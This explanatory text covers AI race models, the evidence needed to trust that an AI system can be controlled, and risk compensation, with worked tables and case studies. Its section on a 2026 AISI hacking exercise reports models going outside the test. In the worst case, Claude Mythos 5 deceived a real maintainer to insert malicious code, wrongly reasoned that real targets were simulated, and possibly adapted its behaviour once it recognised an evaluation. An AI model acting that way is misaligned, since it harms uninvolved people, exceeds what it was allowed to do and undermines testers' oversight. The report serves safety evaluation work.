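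Distrust is a bigger obstacle to stopping than slow news. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival will never stop, whatever it sees, which makes stopping first risky. They call such a rival "crazy", but a company that sincerely believed the technology was safe would behave the same way. With a constant hazard of 10% and instant news, a company in the constructed example must think there is at least a 22% chance that its rival is rational in order to stop. If both companies put the chance lower, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The required chance falls to 7% at a hazard of 20%, so companies need more trust to stop when the danger is smaller.

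Delayed news combined with distrust can produce three zones. The table uses the rates in Fudenberg and Koh's main example, treated as yearly figures: a profit gain of 50% from a company's own progress, a loss of 25% from its rival's, a hazard of 100% and a discount rate of 10%. News takes two years on average to arrive.

| Believed chance that the rival is rational | What two rational companies do |
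|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They race until disaster strikes |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may stop together at once or race forever |
| Above 17.4% | They may stop together at once, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust grows |

In the middle zone, each company is willing to stop if the other stops at the same time, but neither will stop first. In the top zone, a company can gain by stopping first. If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the probability that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4%.

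Faster detection can make it harder for companies to stop a race, although it helps once it is fast enough. Suppose each company sees an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, they can still stop together immediately. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each company loses little by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. If detection takes less than about seven months, the rival responds so quickly that stopping first is worth the risk. In this example, faster detection causes harm only when the believed chance is between about 7% and 12%, so it is a poor argument against monitoring in general.

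### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models companies that can slow down and speed up again, as real ones can. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum rate of capability growth. There is no risk as long as the leading company's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold there is a hazard, which may grow as the company moves further past it.

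Companies that race always go at top speed. Companies that pace move together at the speed of safety research once they are level, and a leader may wait for its rival to catch up. If a is the proportional gain in a company's profits from its own progress and b the loss from its rival's, racing together adds

(1 − g)(a − b)

to the growth of each company's profits. When the hazard is lower than this, both companies earn more by racing, danger included, and racing is the only possible outcome of the two. When the hazard is higher than

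(1 − g)a,

pacing is the only one, because a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the two values, both companies would rather pace, but either pattern can persist. A company that expects its rival to race will race as well.

With the constructed example's gain of 8% and loss of 5%, and safety research at half of top speed, the boundaries are 1.5% and 4% a year. If safety research moves at three quarters of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.75% and 2%, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. Patience also makes pacing more attractive when the hazard grows with distance, since the worst of the danger comes later in the race.

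Pacing can fail if capabilities are already far ahead of safety. The leader would have to wait a long time for safety research to catch up and would be exposed to the hazard throughout, so it may prefer to keep racing and stay ahead.

It can also fail if companies hide their best systems. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company could race in secret during that time. By the time its rival found out and responded, the company would have a lasting lead. The next table applies the formulas to the constructed example, with safety research at half of top speed, a discount rate of 5%, and a hazard that is constant above the safety threshold.

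| Hazard per year | If capabilities are public | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Racing only | None |
| 1.6% | Racing or pacing | 1.1 years |
| 2% | Racing or pacing | 6 years |
| 3% | Racing or pacing | 22 years |
| 5% | Pacing only | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the lag.

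### When the danger cancels out

Some economists conclude that a shared danger doesn't restrain rivals. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a winner-takes-all race to AGI that is already under way. A catastrophe would ruin leader and follower alike, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on when the rivals deploy, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss.

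*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they think it would be less bad, the leader may pause while the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake. A 2025 RAND study, which Tan discusses, also finds that restraint can be stable, provided that the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of building AGI first.

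Tan and *Racing to Ruin* disagree about whether a competitor's restraint can change what its rival does. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate regardless, so a competitor that waits is exposed to the same catastrophe and also loses the prize. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can lead its rival to stop too, which removes the danger. Influence mattered in the break-even rule as well, where a rival's possible disaster affected the developer's decision only if the developer's own choice could prevent it. Tan's result therefore fits rivals who have given up on influencing each other, but it fits poorly when rivals can still respond to what they see.

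### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much coordination could slow a race between three AI laboratories. The race starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

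| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the full hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The middle rows separate two reasons for racing. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is that each laboratory considers the risk to its own value but ignores the risk it imposes on the other two. Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if the laboratories already consider the risk to all three, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The two reasons reinforce each other, so neither percentage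 is the contest's true share.

These numbers describe a scenario, with the 18 months and the 75% taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to reproduce this, so the model is not evidence that laboratories will race this fast. Its results are the differences between the rows, which also depend on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule brings it down to 3.8%, and removing the contest first achieves 69% of the reduction. In the baseline, every laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If each spends 25% instead, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6% with racing and 4.1% under the common rule.

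One careful laboratory can do little by itself. If it cuts its capability research to the 0.06% set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three laboratories to the rule. A voluntary agreement on safety controls, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, doesn't slow this race because it sets no limit on speed.

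Open publication works much better, at least in its ideal form. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead. All three then share one frontier, so each has the same reason for caution as the group, and they slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. Real publication would fall short of this, as Gan acknowledges. A delay gives the publisher a head start, laboratories can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

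Competition matters less when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the laboratories spend more than half their computing power on capability research even when there is no prize for speed, because they want the benefits sooner.

### The danger as officials and developers see it

Governments may accept much larger risks than a company would, because they also fear for their country's power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country racing to build AGI may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the technology. On the last danger, they quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought this way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

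An official need not be a fanatic to race despite a known danger. In the earlier break-even example, success was worth 100 and a disaster was a loss of 1,000. If an official counts a rival's victory as a loss of 120, about an eighth of the disaster, the break-even failure probability is 20%. If the rival's victory seems as bad as the disaster, the break-even probability is 100%, and knowing the danger no longer deters the official at all.

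We can only guess whether officials would think like this about AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case where the United States risked nuclear war, and suggest that governments might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and say that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. American officials could accept a double-digit risk to win a race they had largely imagined, although China might join in if it came to believe the race was real.

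Developers who think they can control a system, by contrast, see little danger. In the constructed example, a company that puts the hazard at 1% a year is below both boundaries, so it races even with better information about its rival. Racing may do little harm if that estimate is right. But if the true hazard is 5%, only pacing would last under an accurate estimate, and the company's confidence means that only racing does. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make companies and governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done.

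For narrow AI, the hazard in this calculation can be low even when outsiders face serious harm, because a disaster counts in Fudenberg and Koh's models only if it ends the companies' profits. But narrowness can also give companies a reason to stop. Once a specialised product works well, more capability may add little to its profits, and if further scaling raises them by only 1% a year, a hazard just above 1% is enough to stop it. Companies have less reason to hold back from launching a dangerous tool than from improving one, because a first version brings in sales where there were none, and a hazard of a few per cent is small compared with that gain.

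One company that is confident in its controls can keep all the others racing. Its rivals can't easily tell whether it sincerely trusts those controls or will never stop, and the difference doesn't affect their decision. A cautious company that expects to face such a rival has little reason to stop first, however well it understands the danger. To change that, it needs evidence that will convince its rivals of the danger too.

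## What would justify confidence that an AI system can be controlled

In the race models, a company that estimates the yearly risk of disaster at 1% may keep going where one that estimates it at 5% would slow down, so how companies arrive at these estimates matters a lot. Since nobody can measure the risk directly, people have to check whether the system and its surroundings have features that make control likely, and how good the evidence for each feature is.

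### Seven conditions

A task is bounded if someone can write down in advance what the system will receive, what it may produce and what counts as a mistake. Estimating stroke risk from 20 measurements is clearly bounded, but answering any question a user might ask is not, because nobody can list the questions. The evidence that a system's task is bounded is a written specification, together with records showing that people keep to it. Users often depart from the specification. For example, a hospital might buy a score for scheduling check-ups and later use it to decide who gets a bed.

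Limiting an AI system's access to the outside world helps control it even when the system is unpredictable. Software that can only display a number can't send money, whatever goes wrong inside it. Engineers can demonstrate that access is limited by listing everything the system can read, change or contact and checking that the list is complete. The limit fails when somebody adds a connection for convenience, or when a person passes on whatever the software suggests without reading it.

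Tests have to resemble real use. The best evidence usually comes from a silent trial, in which the system runs in its intended setting but staff don't see its output, and researchers compare that output with what happened. Tests are misleading when they use cleaner data or different people than real use would involve, or when the system behaves differently because it is being tested.

Someone also has to notice failures in time, and how much time there is depends on the harm. A bank that finds a mistaken payment the same evening can often recover the money, while a nurse may have minutes to catch a wrong dose. Operators can test whether staff notice failures in time by planting known errors and recording how many they find and how quickly. Silent failures, such as an alarm that should have sounded and didn't, are the hardest to notice.

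Detecting a harmful action late matters less if operators can reverse it. A company can show that it can reverse the system's actions by rehearsing the process, for instance by restoring a database from its backup. But nobody can recall a leaked medical record, and a thousand small changes may be impossible to undo even if each would be easy to undo alone.

None of this helps unless the operators have the power and motive to stop the system. Anthropic's scaling policy, its plan for managing risk as its models improve, gives its chief executive and board, among others, a veto over big advances in capability. But as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. Cases where operators stopped something even though it hurt their own interests, such as OpenAI's pauses in 2026,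 are better evidence than a written power to stop.

Finally, the behaviour has to stay the same after the system is updated, copied or stolen. Evidence about one version may not apply to the next, so developers have to repeat the tests after each change. Copies are harder to deal with. Keep The Future Human warns that users can probably remove a powerful model's built-in safety measures once its developer releases it for anyone to modify. A thief can do the same, and because the thief then operates the system, the original developer's willingness to shut it down no longer helps.

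The conditions can partly make up for each other. For example, a spell-checker often makes mistakes but is still controllable, because the writer sees each correction and can undo it.

### A narrow tool that failed

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was very narrow. It calculated a risk score from a patient's records, and a high score could trigger an alert to staff, who decided what to do.

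Epic's internal validation of its sepsis prediction model found an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It also produced alerts in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

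The main data error is leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information about the answer that wouldn't be available when people need the prediction. Casey Ross of the health news outlet STAT reported in 2021 that one of the inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect a diagnosis already being made. Such a score looks like an accurate prediction in old records but comes too late to help on the ward.

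*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this mattered. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as chance.

Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. The company later overhauled the model, dropped antibiotic orders as an input and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

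The sepsis model had a bounded task and almost no access to the world, and any hospital could switch it off. It failed because the tests didn't resemble real use, and hospitals were slow to notice because a missed case produces no alert. A doctor can ignore a false alarm but can't undo a six-hour delay in treatment after a missed case. The narrow task did make the failure much easier to study, since researchers only had to compare the model's scores with diagnoses.

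### How little a clean record shows

Developers often point to a long period without accidents. For common failures this is good evidence, but for rare disasters it is weak.

Suppose that a system has the same chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and that the failures are independent. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so

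(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

After 300 clean trials, a developer can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Even after 3,000 clean trials, a system that customers use a million times a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

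The last row matches the meltdown risk per year that Tegmark cites for nuclear reactors. The world's civil reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years in total, with several meltdowns, so that figure can't have come from a record of meltdown-free operation. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and how those failures could combine. AI developers have no comparable list of parts for a neural network.

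In the earlier break-even example, the developer would build if the chance of disaster was below 9.1%, and 32 trials without a disaster would put the upper bound on that chance below the threshold. The threshold for society as a whole was 1.0%, which would take about 300 such trials. But each trial is an entire project, from launch to retirement, and no developer can run 32 of them before deciding whether to build.

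The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, but evidence for that has to come from something other than the trials, such as limits on what the system can reach. The bound can also be too low. It holds only if the trials resemble later use, testers notice every failure, and the trials are independent. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so 300 runs on similar tasks may provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials.

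### What a model answers and what it does

Testing can do better than waiting for accidents because testers can look for problems. But Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* makes the standard point that most software testing can show that defects are present but not that there are none. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates another difficulty that AI systems add.

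In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, which were supposed to attack a simulated network. According to Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, models took action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's security team later noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

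The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the safeguards the company uses on generally released models were off. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a released product would do this. It shows what can happen when control depends on a model keeping to its task, because few other restraints were in place. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran it only three times would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

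Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Stating in the summary that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise didn't lower the attack rate.

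Other models behaved in similar ways, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

A developer who asks a model what it would do, or gives it a set of ethical questions, is therefore testing its answers, which may be sensible and still predict its conduct badly. Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves this problem. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications of this kind could make monitoring harder. The targets really were simulated in the recreated versions, though not in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues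 advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

Good test results can also mislead. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Anthropic also cautions investors in its share prospectus that a model may recognise an evaluation and adapt its behaviour, according to iDNES.cz's *Naše technologie je pro lidstvo existenční riziko. Společnost Anthropic míří na burzu*. If models do this, good results in a test they can recognise are much weaker evidence than bad ones.

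### Letting outsiders look

A developer's incentive to get the results it wants also biases its own tests. Outside evaluators can correct for this bias if they have enough access to the system and can publish their findings.

Independent evaluators gained better access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but can't block them. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential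 information and ask for delays.

Evaluators inside a company may see systems before release, as Fudenberg and Koh's remedy for secret racing requires. But they can miss problems outside their agreed scope. The companies also chose to grant this access, and even AISI, a government institute, relies on voluntary agreements with the major laboratories.

An outside evaluator normally can't confirm that customers get the model it tested. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a possible solution, a program that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while producing it takes about 72 times the normal amount of computing per processor. Such a proof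 would let an evaluator confirm that customers get the tested model, but confidence in that model would still depend on the quality of the evaluation.

### Putting the evidence into an argument

A safety case connects these pieces of evidence. It starts with a claim, such as "this system won't cause a serious accident in this use", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to support for a narrow system, but it gets harder to support as the system's abilities grow.

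A safety case makes gaps in the evidence visible. One for the sepsis model would have had to claim that the model identifies patients before their doctors do, and somebody would have had to look for evidence of that. But people can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the explosion of a British military aircraft that killed 14 people in 2006, found that this had happened. The people preparing the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

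### What a mathematical proof covers

A proof can rule out a failure for every input, including inputs that no tester would try. AI has extended such proofs well beyond the short programs they covered when Aguirre wrote about guaranteed control. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that the company and its partner Theorem produced about 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

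The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Anthropic expressed the outcome each test checked for as a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proof. Claude's reliability hardly matters, because a wrong proof should fail the check. This is a rare case in which people can safely use an AI system's work without trusting the system.

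EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope of the guarantee.

| | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | Other bugs, such as a wrong answer that triggers no check |
| Code | 239 entry points, compiled for RISC-V processors | Other routes into the same libraries, and versions for other processors |
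| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Environment | One thread, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux | Programs that run several threads, and any difference between the model and a real machine |

Within those limits, the proofs are far stronger than tests. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes an image decoder bug, found by the project, that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Ordinary testing had missed such bugs for years. Claude repaired some of the libraries before proving them safe, so the guarantees for those libraries don't cover the old versions that anyone is still running.

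Earlier projects show where errors tend to remain after formal verification. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) looks back on nine years of HACL*, a cryptographic library Bhargavan helped develop, with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Twice, the developers found that the specification was wrong, so they had been proving the wrong thing. More often, users found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified code that connected the library to different machines. A newer library, libcrux, had a bug in unverified code that his test machines never ran. Bhargavan says nobody has yet found a bug in libcrux's verified parts. A week before he wrote, a critic, Symbolic Software (2026), had pointed out that users of libcrux got corrupted cryptographic operations. Both are right, but the critic's point matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a system.

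Proof checkers can have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, another checker, has had some, and that running versions written in different programming languages makes it unlikely that they all share an unnoticed bug. This risk is small compared with the risk of a wrong or incomplete specification.

Specifications are the main obstacle to proving that an AI system is controllable. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first define how the software should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people use it. A proof could cover "the program stops within one second of receiving a valid stop signal," but not "the assistant never gives harmful advice" until someone defines harmful advice mathematically. Even if an off-switch is proven to work, people might not use it, or a copy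 of the system might be running somewhere else.

### A predictor, an adviser and an agent

The conditions look quite different for a narrow predictor such as a sepsis alarm, a chatbot that advises people on any subject, and an agent that carries out office work.

| Condition | Narrow predictor | Broad advisory tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Yes, if users keep to it | No | Only if the operator restricts the job |
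| Limited access | It displays a score | It displays text, but people may act on it | As limited as its permissions |
| Realistic tests | Practical with local data | Possible only for a sample of questions | Difficult, because realistic tests need realistic access |
| Failures noticed | Staff must follow up missed cases | Users catch obvious errors more easily than plausible ones | Monitoring has to keep up with its actions |
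| Reversible actions | Staff can ignore a score, but not undo missed care | Only until someone follows the advice | A draft is reversible, but a sent message isn't |
| Power and motive to stop | The hospital can switch it off | The developer can withdraw a hosted service, but not a downloaded copy | The operator must be able to halt it halfway through a task |
| Stable behaviour | Retest when patients or treatments change | Retest after every new version | Retest after any change to the model, software or permissions |

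A hospital can satisfy every row for the predictor with ordinary work, such as a silent trial on its own patients and a regular count of missed cases. Confidence in the predictor is easier to justify than confidence in the other two, but the history of the sepsis model suggests that buyers may still skip the work.

Testing can cover only a tiny part of what people will ask the broad adviser, so control depends heavily on its users, who may trust it too much or want help with something harmful. Its developer can reasonably be confident that it won't send an email by itself, but has much weaker grounds for confidence about what millions of people will do with its advice.

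An agent with broad permissions is the hardest case because its own conduct becomes the main safeguard, and AISI's incident shows how badly that can work. An operator gets better evidence of control by depending less on the agent's conduct, which means tight permissions, approval for anything irreversible, and a procedure for halting the agent that staff have rehearsed. An agent that can only reorder office supplies from one supplier, for up to $200 a week, meets more of the conditions than a chatbot that gives medical advice. But it is also worth much less to its developer than an agent that can run the whole office, so every month without an accident makes it more tempting to loosen the limits.

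## How belief in control affects what is built

People are more willing to build a system they believe they can control, and this belief can lead to disaster in three ways. First, better control can make a riskier project worth attempting even if everyone estimates the danger correctly, an effect known as risk compensation. Second, when several developers judge the same system separately, the one that builds it is often the one that most underestimates the danger, even if their estimates are right on average. Third, the average estimate of the danger may be too low, because people overrate their own control and get used to warning signs.

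### Safer technology, bolder projects

If two rivals have the 9.1% break-even probability from the earlier example, neither builds at a 12% chance of disaster as long as it expects the other to hold back. If safety research then cuts that chance to 8%, both build. Assuming their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises from zero to 15.4% (1 − 0.92²).

The rivals end up worse off too. With the earlier payoffs (100 for success, −1,000 for a disaster and −50 for abstaining while the rival succeeds), and assuming any disaster harms both, each expects to lose about 69 when both build. Neither would lose anything if both abstained, but a developer that abstained alone would expect to lose 126, so neither wants to stop alone. When both build, they expect to gain only if the research cuts each developer's chance of causing a disaster below about 4.7%.

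Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reach a similar result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the states have been avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces the overall danger by less than expected, or even increases it. This happens only if the states have been avoiding a riskier version solely because of its danger.

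Suppose the two rivals can also build a modest version, with a 2% chance of disaster and a gain of 30, compared with 100 for the bold version. They prefer the modest version unless the bold version's chance of disaster is below about 8.2%.

| Danger of the bold version | What both rivals deploy | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | The modest version | 4.0% |
| 8% | The bold version | 15.4% |
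| 4% | The bold version | 7.8% |
| 1% | The bold version | 2.0% |

Cutting the danger by a third nearly quadruples the total risk. That risk falls below its original level only when the bold version becomes safer than the modest version was.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, by the same three researchers and two colleagues, in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But if companies already push performance as far as is practical, they can't respond to a safety improvement by being bolder, so every improvement reduces the risk. Safety research is therefore most reliably useful when companies are careless. A breakthrough can also increase the total risk in this model, but only under assumptions so restrictive that Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

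A single developer can undo safety work without any rival. In the model in *Notes on risk compensation*, a developer chooses a level of capability C after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S). The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and any other outcome at C + k, where k is how good life is without the system. It therefore maximises

(C + k) × exp(−C/S),

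which gives C = S − k, or nothing at all if S is less than k. With k = 1, a developer with S = 1 builds nothing. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1 and runs a 39% risk, and at S = 10 it chooses C = 9 and runs a 59% risk. More safety work keeps making things worse, because it works like a price cut on capability.

This strange result holds only if capability has no limit. If nothing above C = 9 is worth having, the developer stops there, and raising S to 100 cuts the risk to 8.6%. The post's example is flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little from a reckless pilot.

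When many narrow tools become safer, their developers have little reason to use the gain to take more risks. A stroke-risk score that is already accurate, for example, can't be made much more useful by accepting more risk, though hospitals could still respond to a safer score by using it on more patients. The developer of an office agent has more ways to trade added safety for usefulness, because each extra permission lets the agent do more work.

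A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI developers weren't holding back much, so safety work had little restraint to weaken. The post's author largely agreed, but expected this to change as systems became more powerful. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that danger now sometimes restrains developers.

### Seat belts, racing cars and masks

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from cars. Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that drivers had taken more risks since the American government began requiring seat belts and other safety features in the 1960s. As he recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he found that the rules led to more accidents but made each one less harmful, so the number of drivers killed didn't change.

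*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) found Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but its effect was much smaller than the engineering gains. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work", though he stands by the theory.

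Pedestrian and cyclist deaths provide a cleaner test because seat belts can't protect people outside the car. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared American states from 1983 to 1997 and found no significant increase in such deaths. They also found that some earlier studies supporting Peltzman were flawed because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts appear to cause deaths.

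*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars, and most estimates again showed no effect on anyone else. But in several versions of the analysis that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside the car rose after states tightened an existing law.

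Racing drivers have more to gain from recklessness than commuters do. According to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. The extra recklessness only partly offset the benefit of safer cars, so total injuries still fell.

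The evidence on face masks is less clear. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home when they were under mask orders. But *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence that face coverings made people more or less likely to take other precautions. People kept less distance when someone wore a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept the same distance or more in 5 of 6 field experiments.

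Risk compensation thus seems real but usually partial, but these cases may understate it for AI. Anderson and colleagues measured deaths per mile driven, which would miss any deaths caused by people driving more because they felt safer. Seat belts also rarely lead people to take up driving, whereas the larger worry with AI is that developers will start projects they would otherwise have avoided, as in the 12% example.

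Compensation requires people to respond to the size of a danger. Volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment behaved almost identically at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, which is also a reason to expect less compensation.

### The developer who underestimates the danger

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but hadn't. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the case to illustrate that when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it.

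Suppose that a system is too dangerous to build, and that each developer able to build it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of N developers makes the mistake is

1 − 0.9ᴺ,

which is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten. Nobody has to be greedy or biased. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants only the common good, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The pessimists' errors just have no effect, because they can't stop anyone else from building.

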